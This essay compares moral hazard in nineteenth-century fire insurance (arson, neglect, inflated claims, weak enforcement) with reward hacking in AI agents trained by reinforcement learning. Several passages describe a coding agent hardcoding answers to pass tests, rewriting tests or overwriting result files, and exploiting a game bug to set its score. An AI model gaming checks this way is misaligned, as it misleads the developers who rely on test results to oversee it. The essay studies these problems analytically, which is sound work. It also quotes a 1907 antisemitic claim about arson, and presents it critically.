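# Paying AI agents for events they can cause, and what nineteenth-century insurance shows about it

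## What does it mean to cause the event one is paid for?

An insurance policy pays out if a particular event happens, such as a fire, a shipwreck or a death. The person who would collect the money can often cause the event, and in the nineteenth century insurers, judges and legislatures tried several ways to stop people from doing so. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now reward programs for results in a similar way. For example, a program may be rewarded when the software it writes passes a test, but it may be able to get a pass with poor software or by altering the test.

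Suppose a bookseller in Edinburgh in the 1830s has a shop full of unsold novels. They would fetch £600 at auction, but he insured them against fire for £1,000 when he still expected to sell them. If the shop burns and the insurer pays the full sum, he will be £400 better off than if he had auctioned the books. He has the keys to the building, so he could start the fire himself.

The bookseller is invented, but his premium comes from a real table of minimum rates that several Scottish insurers agreed in 1830. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Insurance* (1842 edition) reprints the table. Booksellers paid two shillings a year for each £100 insured, so £1,000 of cover cost £1 a year, plus 30 shillings in government duty.

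### How a fire policy works

The yearly payment is the premium, and the document that sets out the terms is the policy. In return for the premium, the insurer takes on the risk of a paid-for event, meaning the event on which a payment depends, which here is a fire in the shop. After a fire, the bookseller makes a claim, stating what he lost and offering proof. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica, most British insurers of the time also required a certificate from the parish minister and some reputable householders, who declared that they knew him and believed he had suffered the loss by misfortune and without fraud. If the minister refused to sign, even if he was wrong to refuse, the insurer owed nothing.

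All this rested on the principle of indemnity, under which insurance repays a loss and never leaves the insured better off. *The Indemnity Principle From a Financial to a Functional Paradigm* (Thomas and Wilson, 2023) describes how American insurers interpreted this strictly when they standardised property insurance in the nineteenth century. The policyholder could recover only the property's cash value, less depreciation. Similarly, in Britain, the sum named in a fire policy was only the maximum payout. Under this principle, the bookseller should receive £600, whatever sum his policy names.

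The bookseller is over-insured, meaning that his cover exceeds what he would lose. This does no harm so long as the insurer can establish that the novels were worth £600, but after a fire the insurer can no longer examine them. Andrew Peabody complained in *Fires in American Cities* (1874) that claimants in the United States generally received everything they asked for. When an insurer did object, he wrote, they received whatever their account books showed, and a dishonest owner could prepare those in advance. Even an honest ledger would help the bookseller, because it records what he paid for the novels, which is more than anyone would pay now.

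The payee's stake is what he loses if the event occurs, before counting any payment. The bookseller's stake is £600. The law required every policyholder to have a stake, which it called an insurable interest. In British fire insurance, he needed this interest both when he took out the policy and when the loss happened. He did not need to own the insured property. A mortgage lender could insure a building, an innkeeper his lodgers' luggage, and the master of a boarding school his pupils' belongings.

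A wager policy is one whose holder has no stake in what it insures. If a stranger insures the bookshop for £1,000, a fire costs him nothing and pays him the whole sum. His contract looks the same on paper as the owner's, as George Savage, an American writer on fire insurance, admitted in 1842. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) quotes a passage in which Savage compared a policy at a premium of one per cent to a bet of ninety-nine dollars to one that the property will not burn. He thought the moral difference lay in the buyer's intention, since an owner wants protection from a loss and a stranger hopes for a gain. That distinction works in clear cases, but the over-insured bookseller is an owner protecting his goods for the first £600 and in the stranger's position for the remaining £400.

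### Three ways to profit from a policy

The crudest method is to cause the event. Peabody listed the signs that made neighbours suspect an owner: the fire started inside the building soon after he had left or had sent his assistants home early, it spread faster than an accidental fire could, and certain valuables were elsewhere that night. Peabody was sure that such fires were very numerous, but he named no case and conceded that nobody could obtain statistics on fires. His essay is therefore better evidence of what informed people believed than of how often owners burned their own shops.

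Some owners don't set fires but stop taking trouble to prevent them. Peabody wrote that older readers could remember when the head of a household or business inspected the hearths every night, first with a lantern and then in the dark, by sight and smell. Insurance had made people feel safe enough to give this up, or to put off repairs they knew were necessary. Some even hoped for a fire. Peabody had known the trustees of a church to say openly that they wished it would burn, because they had insured it for its full worth and the congregation would never agree to replace it while it stood. He thought such men would not set a fire, but would be slow to find a crack in the stovepipe.

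By their own account, those trustees had respected indemnity by not over-insuring. They still preferred the fire, because a building can be worth less to its owners than its price. Insurance can also make an owner careless even when he does not want a fire. Each pound of cover reduces what he would lose by a pound, so he has less reason to get up and check the stove.

The remaining method is to fake or inflate the event, which requires no influence over fires. An owner can claim for goods that were never on the shelves, or put an absurd value on goods that were. In *Friedlander v. the London Assurance Company*, decided in 1832, nobody denied that a fire had done damage or suggested that the claimant had set it. He lost because his valuation was so extravagant that the court treated it as fraudulent. Encyclopaedia Britannica warned that a claimant who did this risked forfeiting everything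 due under the policy, including the amount owed for real losses. Friedlander had tried to change what the insurer believed about an accidental fire.

In practice the methods combine. An insurer that keeps strictly to indemnity pays the bookseller £600 for £600 worth of novels, so arson gains him only the equivalent of a quick sale, which may still tempt him if he has found no buyer. To collect the other £400, he must also misstate what the novels were worth. The distinction still matters because a safeguard against one method may not work against another. A watchman at the door might deter arson but would do nothing about a false ledger, and an audit of the ledger would not get the cracked stovepipe repaired.

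### The term "moral hazard"

American fire insurers named this danger "moral hazard" in the 1860s. The earliest use that Baker found is in Arthur Ducat's guide *The Practice of Fire Underwriting*, first published in 1862. Its 1865 edition defines moral hazard as the "danger proceeding from motives to destroy property by fire, or permit its destruction", which includes both the arsonist and the owner who lets the place burn. (Rowell, in *Moral Hazard in the Australian Market for Comprehensive Automobile Insurance*, dates the term to 1865, the year of the edition Baker quotes.) Insurers also used the term for applicants of doubtful character, whom they preferred to turn away. Rowell thinks this usage should be classed separately, since it concerns who buys insurance rather than what insurance does to the buyer. Kenneth Arrow brought the term into economics with *Uncertainty and the Welfare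 Economics of Medical Care* (1963). He wrote that the insured event ought to lie outside the individual's control, but that in real life it never does completely. Carelessness affects the chance of a house fire, arson is possible, and a patient's medical bill depends on which doctor he picks. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that the problem had little to do with morality, because a patient who uses more care when insurance lowers its price is behaving rationally. Later economists mostly sided with Pauly and widened the idea. Insurers had worried about cover large enough to turn a loss into a gain, whereas in the economists' models any amount of cover weakens the motive to prevent a loss. Moral hazard now means the danger that someone who will be paid if an event occurs will therefore cause it or take less care to prevent it.

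### Paying an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking one action after another and observing the result of each. A coding agent, for example, reads a software project's files, changes some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, separate software gives the result a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make the kinds of action that led to high rewards more likely. To "pay" an agent means only that its training, or its own planning, pushes it towards whatever increases the reward, and the agent receives no money.

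Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy example that shows the parts. An agent walks about a small grid and can push the rocks and diamonds it finds there. One corner of the grid is the goal area. The state of this world at time *t* is the position of everything on the grid, each action leads to a new state, and a reward function turns the state into a number:

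*R*ₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

With two diamonds and one rock in the goal area, the reward is 1. A standard agent chooses actions that maximize the expected sum of these rewards over all time steps. A diamond that arrives early counts again at every later step, so the agent also has a reason to hurry, although the formula has no term for speed.

The formula depends only on where the diamonds are, not on how they got there. This makes it an outcome-based reward, which is a reward given to an AI agent for a result, whatever steps led to it. For example, a coding agent might receive 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are attractive because a developer can set one without knowing how the task should be done. She only has to recognise the result, or write a program that does.

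The comparison with insurance needs some care, because the insurer hopes that the fire never happens, while the developer wants the tests to pass and rewards the agent for causing that. She uses passing tests as a stand-in for the working software she wants, so she has a problem only when the agent makes the tests pass without making the software work.

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose the tests run the new software on five inputs. The agent can write a program that recognises those inputs, prints the expected answers and is useless for anything else. All five passes are real, because the agent did not tamper with the tests, the tests worked correctly, and the program's five answers were right.

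Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent alters the process that computes its reward, or the information that process receives. The coding agent would be tampering if it rewrote the tests so that they always passed, or overwrote the file that stores the results. Everitt and colleagues draw the same boundary, using "reward hacking" for unintended reward obtained for any reason and "tampering" only when the agent improperly influences the reward process itself. An agent that merely exploits a badly chosen formula is therefore not tampering. They also separate the reward the agent observes from the reward its designers intended, and tampering weakens or breaks the connection between the observed reward and the task.

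An agent can tamper with the reward function, the code that turns a state into a number. For example, some versions of the video game *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves in the game, and a capable enough agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also tamper with the function's input. If a camera counted the diamonds in the goal area, an agent could hold a picture of diamonds in front of the lens, and the function would correctly compute a reward from false information.

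Friedlander's inflated claim is like the picture of diamonds, since both give false information to the person or system that decides the payment. A policyholder who forged a higher sum into the policy would be closer to the *Super Mario* case. In arson, the offence most people associate with insurance, the fire is as real as the five passes and an honest investigator will report that the shop burned, so arson does not resemble tampering. A neglectful policyholder resembles an agent that earns a reward for each fault it repairs and has no reason to prevent new ones.

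The obvious response is to forbid the payee to cause the event. An insurer can write into the policy that it will not pay an owner who burns his own shop, and a developer can instruct an agent to leave the tests alone. Both rules are easy to write but harder to check. An owner on his own premises can pick the hour and hide his preparations, which is why Peabody thought that proof was generally impossible. An agent may take thousands of steps that no person ever reads. An uncheckable ban is one whose breach the rule-maker can seldom detect or prove, and both the insurer and the developer may have written one. This raises two questions about the bookseller and the coding agent: what follows when the payee can cause the event, and what use is a ban when the person who imposed it cannot prove that anyone has broken it?

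## When is it worth causing the event, and when does a ban change that?

Whether the Edinburgh bookseller would gain by burning his shop depends on four numbers. V is his stake, the £600 his novels would fetch. P is the payment, £1,000 if the insurer pays in full. The policy forbids him to burn the shop, and q is the chance that somebody proves he did, in which case the insurer pays nothing. F is the penalty he would then face, in pounds. Suppose it is £2,000, counting a fine, prison and the loss of his reputation.

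If he sets the fire, he loses the novels for certain. He collects P with probability 1 − q and suffers F with probability q, so burning the shop pays on average when

(1 − q)P − qF > V

Suppose the authorities can prove one arson in twenty, so q is 0.05. The left side is 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 850. The fire costs him £600 and brings in an average of £850 after the expected penalty, so setting it is profitable even though the policy forbids it and the penalty is twice the sum insured.

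Rearranged, the same condition is P − V > q(P + F). The left side, £400, is his profit if nobody proves anything. P + F, or £3,000, is the amount he loses through proof, because he forfeits the payment and also suffers the penalty. The fire is no longer worth setting once q exceeds (P − V)/(P + F), which is 400/3,000, or about 0.13. The table applies this formula to some other payees, with F at £2,000 throughout.

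| Payee | V | P | Burning pays until q reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-insured bookseller | £600 | £1,000 | 0.13 |
| Bookseller, payment limited to his loss | £600 | £600 | never pays |
| Stranger with a wager policy | £0 | £1,000 | 0.33 |
| Owner who values £600 of property at £200 | £200 | £600 | 0.15 |

A ban affects the calculation only through q and F. If nobody can prove arson, q is zero and the ban changes nothing, however severe the penalty. Capping the payment so that P is no larger than V works even where arson can't be proved, because the fire then yields no profit. The stranger in the third row has no stake at all, so the authorities would have to prove more than one arson in three to deter him.

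The last row shows how a cap can fail. This owner wants to leave the trade but cannot find a buyer, so property with a market value of £600 is worth only £200 to him. His insurer caps the payment at market value, believing that this satisfies indemnity. At q = 0.05, a fire still brings him £470 on average, against a loss of £200. He is harder to deter than the over-insured bookseller because the gap between P and V is £400 for both men, but he has a smaller payment to forfeit. A cap therefore works only if the insurer knows the owner's true stake, and the owner, who knows it best, has a reason to overstate it. With an AI agent, it is not even obvious what, if anything, the agent stands to lose.

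### Why not raise the penalty?

In theory, a large F can make up for a small q. The over-insured bookseller's fire stops paying once F passes £7,000 if q is 0.05, or £39,000 if q is 0.01.

Economists have a respectable argument for imposing large fines on few offenders. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first printed in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more benefit from it than from spending his time and resources in other ways. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about the average result, society can convict fewer of them, fine each one more, and get the same deterrence for less money. Becker's logic leads to convicting almost nobody and fining the few who are convicted enormous amounts. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*,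 say that when the chance of detection is fixed, the fine should equal the harm divided by that chance. An act that does £600 of harm and is detected one time in twenty would carry a fine of £12,000.

The bookseller does not have £12,000, and a fine cannot take more than the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that when an offender's wealth is less than the harm, even the largest fine he can pay deters too little. Arson makes this worse because the fire destroys part of the wealth that could have paid the fine. If the bookseller owns £400 besides his novels, a fine can take only that £400, and q must exceed 0.29 to make the fire unprofitable. If he owns nothing else, he risks only the insurance money, and q must exceed 0.4. An owner close to ruin is also likely to be the one who most wants cash for unsold stock.

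Offenders who can't pay a fine can still be imprisoned, but longer sentences may not make up for rare convictions. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the first years may hurt the most, because of brutal treatment and the stigma of imprisonment, and that people tend to give little weight to years far in the future. A sentence twice as long may therefore deter much less than twice as much. According to the survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, most statistical studies find that the probability of punishment deters crime, and that severity also does, but to a lesser degree.

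A heavier penalty can also reduce the chance of a conviction. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment too harsh, and that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for lesser crimes, though the sentence was seldom carried out. Suppose q is 0.14 and F is £2,000, which is just enough to deter the over-insured bookseller. Parliament then doubles F to £4,000, and juries convict half as often. The expected penalty is still £280, but the bookseller now keeps the insurance money 93 times in 100 instead of 86. After the expected penalty, the fire brings in £650 on average instead of £580, so burning is profitable again.

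Courts also make mistakes in both directions, and both kinds weaken a ban. Suppose that a person has a one-in-five chance of standing trial, whether or not he is guilty, and that the fine is £2,000. If courts never err, guilt adds £400 to his expected fine. If they acquit a quarter of the guilty and convict a tenth of the innocent, a guilty person expects to pay £300 and an innocent one £40, so guilt adds only £260. The general expression is

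(1 − a − c) × p × f

where *p* is the chance of standing trial, *f* the fine, *a* the share of guilty defendants whom courts acquit and *c* the share of innocent ones whom they convict. An insurer that responds to weak evidence by rejecting every suspicious claim would therefore lose some of the deterrence it hoped to gain, besides cheating honest customers.

A rule-maker may do better by forbidding something easier to detect. Polinsky and Shavell compare penalties for causing harm with penalties for acts that make harm more likely, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank. Penalties for risky acts can be smaller, because the expected harm from a bad tank is less than the harm from an actual spill, so offenders are more likely to be able to pay them. In the bookseller's case, the insurer might penalise a cracked stovepipe, which an inspector can find before a fire starts. This helps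 against neglect, but an owner who intends to burn his shop can avoid the penalty by keeping the stovepipe in good repair.

### Care that nobody observes

Limiting P to V removes the profit from arson but gives the bookseller no reason to be careful. If the insurer will replace everything he loses, he is as well off after a fire as before it. Suppose that his shop has a 2 per cent chance of burning in any year, that checking the stove every night would reduce this to 1 per cent, and that he would pay £3 a year to avoid the trouble of checking. Without insurance, the check saves him an average of £6 a year, so he does it. With £300 of cover it saves him only £3, and with any more cover he skips it. A clause requiring the check would be nearly useless, because skipping it leaves no evidence.

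He pays for his own neglect, because an insurer that foresees it must charge at least £12 a year for full cover, when £6 would be enough for a careful man. He would promise to check the stove in return for the lower premium, since the £6 he would save is worth more to him than the £3 of trouble. But the insurer knows that once he has the policy, he will have no reason to keep the promise.

Two papers from 1979 turned this problem into a theory of contracts. One of them, *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979), considered a single possible loss and compared cases where the insurer observes how much care the insured person takes with cases where it does not. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) set out the problem for losses of any size. A person with wealth *w* pays a premium *r*, suffers a loss *x* and receives a payment *I*(*x*), which leaves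 him with *w* − *r* − *x* + *I*(*x*). He dislikes both risk and the effort of taking care. The best contract makes him as well off as possible, given that the premium must cover the insurer's expected payments and that he will choose his level of care to suit himself after signing.

The best amount of cover is always more than none and less than full. Parra and Winter prove this by considering a small change from each extreme. If a person who dislikes risk has no insurance, a first pound of cover removes some of his risk. It may make him slightly less careful, but the insurer bears so little of the loss that this adds almost nothing to the premium. With full cover, he is equally well off whether or not the shop burns, so giving up the last pound exposes him to negligible risk. But the insurer still bears almost all of the loss, so any extra care he takes noticeably lowers the premium.

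How much of a loss the insured should bear depends on what his care affects. Holmström (1979) proved in *Moral Hazard and Observability* that if care changes only the chance of a loss, the best policy has a deductible: the insured bears the first part of any loss and the insurer pays the rest. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains this with a burglary. A householder's precautions can make a break-in less likely, but they do not affect how much the burglar takes. A break-in is evidence that he may have been careless, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence, so there is no point in making him pay more for a larger loss.

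The answer reverses if care affects only the size of the loss. A householder can't prevent an earthquake, for example, but can fix the shelves to the wall. Parra and Winter show that the best policy then pays small losses in full and only part of large ones. Without a further restriction, their formula would pay more than the loss when the damage was slight, as a reward for good preparation. They require that the payment never exceed the loss, because the insured could cause a loss himself. Modern theory therefore also includes the indemnity principle, as a separate condition that the economist has to add.

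This requires the insurer to know how large the loss was. When it cannot find out, it can offer only a fixed sum. Parra and Winter's example is the cover some credit cards give for delayed luggage, where a delay may cost one traveller nothing and force another to buy a suit. For people with ordinary attitudes to risk, the best fixed sum would be higher than the average loss if they had no influence over the event. If they can affect its probability, the best sum is smaller. Any fixed payment will still exceed some people's losses, and they will be glad of the event. Travellers can do little to delay their own suitcases, but a shop owner can more easily cause an insured loss.

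The burglary example follows from a more general result, which Holmström calls the informativeness principle and credits to both himself and Shavell. When a payer already uses one measure of performance, further evidence improves the contract if and only if it provides information about what the payee did that the first measure does not. Even very noisy evidence can meet this test. The bookseller's insurer could improve the contract by using a night watchman's record of when the lamps went out, but not by using the price of novels in the following week.

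The theory also includes an extreme case in which rare, severe punishment can replace observation. James Mirrlees considered an agent whose output equals his effort plus a normally distributed random error. The employer pays a fixed wage unless output falls below some very low level, and then punishes him harshly. By lowering that level and increasing the punishment together, the employer can get as close as it likes to the result it would achieve if it could see the effort. Holmström explains that this works because extremely low output is overwhelming evidence of slacking, and because the model sets no limit on how badly off the agent can become. A fire insurer has neither advantage, since an accidental fire can look just like a deliberate one and a bankrupt shopkeeper has little left to lose.

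### When only part of the job is measured

So far the payee has decided only one thing, such as whether to burn the shop or how much care to take. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an agent who divides his effort between several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. A salesman, for example, can sell more goods or protect the firm's reputation. The firm can count sales exactly but can judge its reputation only from scattered complaints. If it pays a high commission on sales, he loses commission whenever he spends time on a difficult customer instead of selling.

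The firm can reward reputation directly, even with a poor measure of it, or reduce the commission so that the salesman gives up less by looking after customers. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, the firm needs both done, and it cannot measure reputation, the best commission is zero. The salesman will still do some work if he prefers that to complete idleness. The firm may therefore be better off not paying for sales, even if it can measure them perfectly.

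Holmström describes a related model in which the second activity is manipulation. The measure rises by one point for each unit of real work or manipulation, but the employer values only the work. Suppose that a unit of real work is worth £1 to the employer, and that each activity costs the agent, in pounds, half the square of the number of units he does. If the employer pays *b* pounds per point, the agent does *b* units of each. The work is worth *b* pounds and the two activities together cost *b*² pounds, so the two parties' combined gain is *b* − *b*², which is greatest when the rate is 50 pence. At a rate of £1 the gain is zero, because the work is worth £1 and the work and the manipulation each cost the agent 50 pence. If manipulation were three times as costly to the agent, the best rate would rise to 75 pence.

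The two remedies in this model correspond to the ban and the cap. An enforceable ban deters manipulation, which lets the employer pay more for results. Without one, a lower rate reduces manipulation without anyone having to be caught, but it also reduces honest work. An insurer gives up much less by limiting P to V, because it never wanted to encourage fires.

Schools in Atlanta show what can happen when the rate is high. After a 2001 law attached consequences to pupils' test results, investigators found cheating on the 2009 test at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. They had falsified the information behind the score, like the agent that holds a picture of diamonds up to the camera. At the bank Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These were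 real accounts and counted toward the targets, but nobody used them. A coding agent can likewise falsify its test results, or write code that passes the tests but is of no use.

### What the calculation leaves out

All this assumes a payee who calculates and has no conscience. At q = 0.05 and F = £2,000, burning is profitable under the inequality for anyone with £600 of goods and more than about £737 of cover. Over-insurance by a quarter would be enough, but most people would not burn down a shop for £250, and many would not do it for any sum.

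The formula can include scruples as a further cost. If the bookseller would give up more than £250 to avoid being an arsonist, the fire in the first example is no longer worth setting. Becker included a person's willingness to break the law among the things that determine how many offences he commits, and suggested that education might reduce that willingness. But a number for conscience explains little unless someone can measure it independently, which the insurer cannot do.

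According to Baker, nineteenth-century insurers understood moral hazard as bad character combined with temptation, and economists later kept only the temptation. Baker argues that the usual economic accounts exaggerate how much real insurance changes people's behaviour. He was mainly criticising arguments for cutting welfare and compensation for injured workers, and his objection is strongest there, since few people would choose to be hurt for a payment that covers part of their wages. The objection is weaker when a policyholder would make a £400 profit from a fire.

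The inequality also assumes that the bookseller is indifferent to risk, so that a 5 per cent chance of losing £2,000 matters to him as much as a certain loss of £100. Someone who buys insurance for protection presumably dislikes risk, and would be easier to deter with a large penalty. But criminals seemed to Becker to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his theory means that they like risk. An insurer that sets its rules with ordinary policyholders in mind may therefore misjudge the owners who burn their shops, who may not share the same attitude to risk.

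The q that matters is the payee's own estimate. If the bookseller believes that the authorities prove one arson in five, he will leave the shop alone even if the true figure is one in twenty. If he has watched several neighbours collect on their insurance after suspicious fires, he may underestimate the figure.

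## Why could insurers not enforce the rule against burning one's own property?

Arson was a crime, and an owner who burned his own shop lost his claim on the policy. These rules could deter the Edinburgh bookseller only if he thought someone might prove he had set the fire. The surviving figures are poor, but they suggest proof was rare in both Britain and the United States.

### Why proof failed

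In March 1867 M'Lagan, a member of Parliament, asked the House of Commons to set up a committee on protection against fire. His speech, recorded in Hansard, shows how little anyone knew about the causes of fires. The only regular reports came from the London Fire Brigade, whose men made inquiries as soon as they had put a fire out. They could find no cause for 474 of London's 1,487 fires in 1864, or for 589 of 1,338 in 1866. The 1866 share was 44 per cent, though M'Lagan gave it as 36.

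A fire destroys much of the evidence of how it started, and an owner alone in his shop at night has no witnesses. Braidwood, the brigade's late superintendent, had been sure that many fires were deliberate, but he was judging from circumstances such as recent insurance, debt, a claim for a doubtful quantity of stock, or complete plans for a new building produced as soon as the old one had burned. Such facts show that an owner stood to gain from a fire, but they don't rule out an accident.

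A fire that goes out early leaves more evidence, but the owner may destroy it before the insurer sees it. CrimeReads' *Zucker and Blum* describes a New York shopkeeper whose building survived the fire he had set. A few days later, he went back and pulled down parts of the chimney and walls before the insurer's adjuster came to inspect the damage and settle the claim. He was not charged until 1895, three years after the fire.

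An insurer that refused to pay because it suspected arson had to persuade a court that its customer was a criminal. According to the magazine Financial History (2011), American juries before the Civil War were hostile to insurance companies, and many companies settled for this reason and to protect their future business. In 1854 New Castle Mutual, in Delaware, told a policyholder named John Barr that it owed him nothing because the use of his property no longer matched the policy, but then paid him $417.81. Insurers in the United Kingdom also lost in court. *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk* (Pearson, 2002) mentions two life insurers that disputed a widow's claims in Dublin in 1830. Her husband, an attorney, had died of a tumour shortly after taking out large policies on his own life, and the insurers failed to convince the court that this was fraud.

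Many insurers did not try very hard to enforce the rule. The Times, in *Protection of Life and Property Against Fire* (1867), explained that the companies had an interest in catching arsonists but a greater interest in being popular, so they were very reluctant to prosecute anyone or dispute a claim. M'Lagan blamed competition between insurers. Kinnaird, who seconded his motion, said insurers preferred to pay a disputed claim because investigating it cost so much.

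This was reasonable for each company but bad for insurers as a group. An insurer that took an owner to court bore the expense and got a reputation for not paying, while its competitors shared the benefit if other owners were deterred. American insurers partly solved this problem by paying for prosecutions jointly. Their trade association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, was offering rewards for arson convictions by the mid-1870s. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916), a history that the Board endorsed, credits the reward fund with the punishment of nearly 400 criminals. If the fund operated continuously from the mid-1870s to 1916, that is about ten people a year, in a country that by Brearley's count had 1,500 fires a day.

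### How many owners did it, and how many did the courts convict?

Estimates of how many fires were arson varied widely. The Times put the share at a third, but conceded that this was only a presumption. Payne, a coroner who for a time held inquests on fires in the City of London, called 23 per cent of them clearly wilful. Many Americans used to believe that half of their fires were criminal. Brearley says that this was false and that the true share was small, but gives no figure. Alexander Campbell published a book on the subject in 1902, and The Spectator's review *Insurance and Crime* (1903) remarked that even people who ought to know thought a very high proportion of fires were arson.

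The reasoning behind the high estimates was weak. The Times pointed out that five-sixths of London's unexplained fires were on insured property, where somebody had a motive. But M'Lagan quoted an 1865 paper by Chadwick, who found that nearly three-quarters of all burnt properties were insured. If both figures are right, unexplained fires were only slightly more likely than fires in general to be on insured property.

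Chadwick found that fewer than half of all properties were insured, so insured buildings must have burned at nearly three times the rate of uninsured ones, or more. Arson would produce this pattern, but so would careless policyholders, or people in dangerous trades buying more insurance. Even when an insured building was burned deliberately, the policyholder wasn't always responsible. The Times reported that some warehouse workers started fires to hide their thefts.

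Convictions are easier to count, and M'Lagan gave figures for them, apparently from a single American city that he did not name. Its courts had convicted one arsonist in thirty years. The city then appointed a fire marshal, who examined every fire and could question witnesses on oath. Twelve years later there were about fifty arrests and six convictions a year. The marshal had classed 61 fires as deliberate in the latest half-year, so even with him investigating, roughly one arson in twenty led to a conviction. That happens to be the chance of proof at which the over-insured bookseller's fire was profitable. The real chance of proof could have been higher, since an insurer might defeat a claim without a conviction, or lower, since the marshal presumably mistook some arsons for accidents.

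Investigation might deter owners even if it convicts few of them. M'Lagan reported that incendiary fires in Baltimore fell from about 149 a year to ten within six years, after the city appointed an inspector to look into every fire. But these figures are weak evidence of deterrence, because the inspector decided which fires to call incendiary and a falling number made his work look successful.

London's experience is better documented and less encouraging. Coroners held inquests on fires there until about 1860, when the Court of Queen's Bench ruled that they had no power to do so unless somebody had died. The committee M'Lagan obtained recommended restoring the power. When he asked in 1868 what the government intended, the home secretary thought it would do something about suspicious fires but, according to Hansard, gave no definite pledge. In 1888 a private act gave the power to the City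 of London alone. Three years later, Hansard records, another home secretary told the Commons that juries in 38 inquests had found seven accidents and one fire set by an unknown person, and could not determine the cause of the other thirty. The City authorities nevertheless believed that the inquests deterred arson.

The City's coroner, F. J. Waldo, later published a longer tally in a letter to The Spectator (Waldo 1921). He had investigated some 3,250 fires in twenty years and held inquests on 110 of them. Juries returned eighteen verdicts of arson, and the criminal courts convicted three men. Three convictions for eighteen verdicts is a rate of about 0.17, enough to deter the over-insured bookseller, whose fire stops being profitable when the chance of conviction reaches about 0.13. But this assumes that the juries identified every arson. If even one in fifty of the 3,250 fires was deliberate,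 there were 65 arsons, and the chance of conviction was below one in twenty. Waldo still thought the inquests worthwhile and, according to Ewen's *Lessons from a Forgotten Disaster*, consistently argued for giving coroners throughout the country the same power.

### Judging the applicant instead

Insurers could seldom prove that an owner had burned his own property, so they tried to predict whether he might. The *Aetna Guide to Fire Insurance* (1867), which Baker quotes, told the company's agents to consider the moral hazard before anything else and gave them a list of questions. These included whether the applicant's business was profitable, whether he had been trying to sell it, whether his stock was fresh or unsalable, and whether its value justified the amount of insurance he wanted.

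These questions were sensible because they concerned the applicant's stake, but the agent asked them when he sold the policy. The Edinburgh bookseller would have passed, since he still expected to sell his novels when he insured them. He had a reason to burn them only after they failed to sell.

The agent also had to learn whether the applicant was an old resident or a stranger, peaceable or quarrelsome, popular or disliked, and whether anyone had threatened him. But local opinion could be a poor guide. Brearley describes a gang in the American Midwest that burned property worth several hundred thousand dollars across five or six states and murdered someone who might have talked. Its members included a banker, a wholesale merchant, several churchgoers and several insurance agents, most of whom would presumably have done well on the Aetna's questions.

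Insurers usually charged more to insure a risky building, such as a wooden house among brick ones, but they refused to insure a man they distrusted at any price. In 1855 a New York insurance journal proposed varying premiums with character, but Baker found no sign that fire or life insurers ever tried it. He thinks the reason was moral. Many people regarded insurance as a kind of gambling and an encouragement to crime, and companies could show that their trade was respectable by turning away disreputable customers.

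There was also a practical reason. An owner has already paid his premium by the time he thinks about arson, so a higher premium would not reduce his profit from the fire. Raising premiums may also drive away honest customers, while a man who expects to collect £1,000 will hardly object to paying £5 instead of £1. Baker's explanation is more convincing for people who were merely careless, because an insurer could have charged them enough to cover their extra fires, as it did with owners of wooden houses.

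Judging applicants by reputation was hard on people who had no local reputation or who belonged to a group the insurer disliked. Arthur Ducat's guide from the 1860s told agents to reject strangers, itinerant traders and unpopular people, among others, unless they had good reason to trust them. In 1907 an American trade journal, *Insurance Monitor*, published an article on "fraudulent Jewish losses". The article acknowledged that some Jews were honourable, but called it "a notorious fact" that the dishonest ones turned to arson, and accused underwriters who ignored this of wronging their companies. Baker found that writers of the period rarely gave evidence that the people they wanted to exclude had more fires.

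British insurers had similar prejudices. Pearson examines how they dealt with Jews and the Irish, two groups that underwriters considered a special problem. Life insurers did have one real difficulty with Irish applicants, because parish records in Ireland were scarce and unreliable, but they could have asked for other documents. Treating nationality as a sign of dishonesty penalised applicants for something they could not change, and gave honest applicants no way to distinguish themselves from frauds.

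### Agents who were paid to say yes

The agent who asked these questions usually earned a commission. An American manual of 1882 gave the general rate as 15 per cent of the premiums an agent collected, regardless of what the company later paid in claims. At a premium of one per cent, an agent earned $9 for selling $6,000 of cover, and $15 if he let the customer insure the same goods for $10,000. He earned nothing if he turned the customer away.

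Insurance agents were in the same position as the salesman in Holmström and Milgrom's theory. The company could measure the premiums exactly but had little idea how carefully an agent had judged the applicant. Samuel Weed, recalling his work as an agent in the 1860s, wrote that head office learned the customer's name, the figures and dates on the policy, and a line or two on whether it covered a building or its contents. The manuals warned agents not to let commissions cloud their judgement, but companies could not check whether they obeyed this rule either.

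British companies required most new agents to provide a guarantee roughly equal to the agency's expected yearly income. According to Pearson, it mainly protected the companies against agents who defaulted or committed fraud, so an agent who merely chose bad customers had little to fear from it.

Nobody recorded how often agents ignored the rules on character. But over-insurance was common enough in the United States that about half the states passed valued policy laws around the end of the century. That could hardly have happened if agents had obeyed the rule against over-insurance. Baker infers that agents also sold policies to people whom head office would have rejected. The inference is reasonable, because agents earned the same commission on those policies and head office would have found a doubtful character even harder to detect than an excessive sum.

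### Conditions that voided the policy

An insurer could also refuse to pay without proving who had lit the fire. From at least the middle of the century, American fire policies contained conditions intended to control moral hazard, and breaking one voided the policy. For example, the owner lost his cover if he had a smaller interest in the property than he had declared. This was much easier to prove than arson, because the insurer could look up who owned the building.

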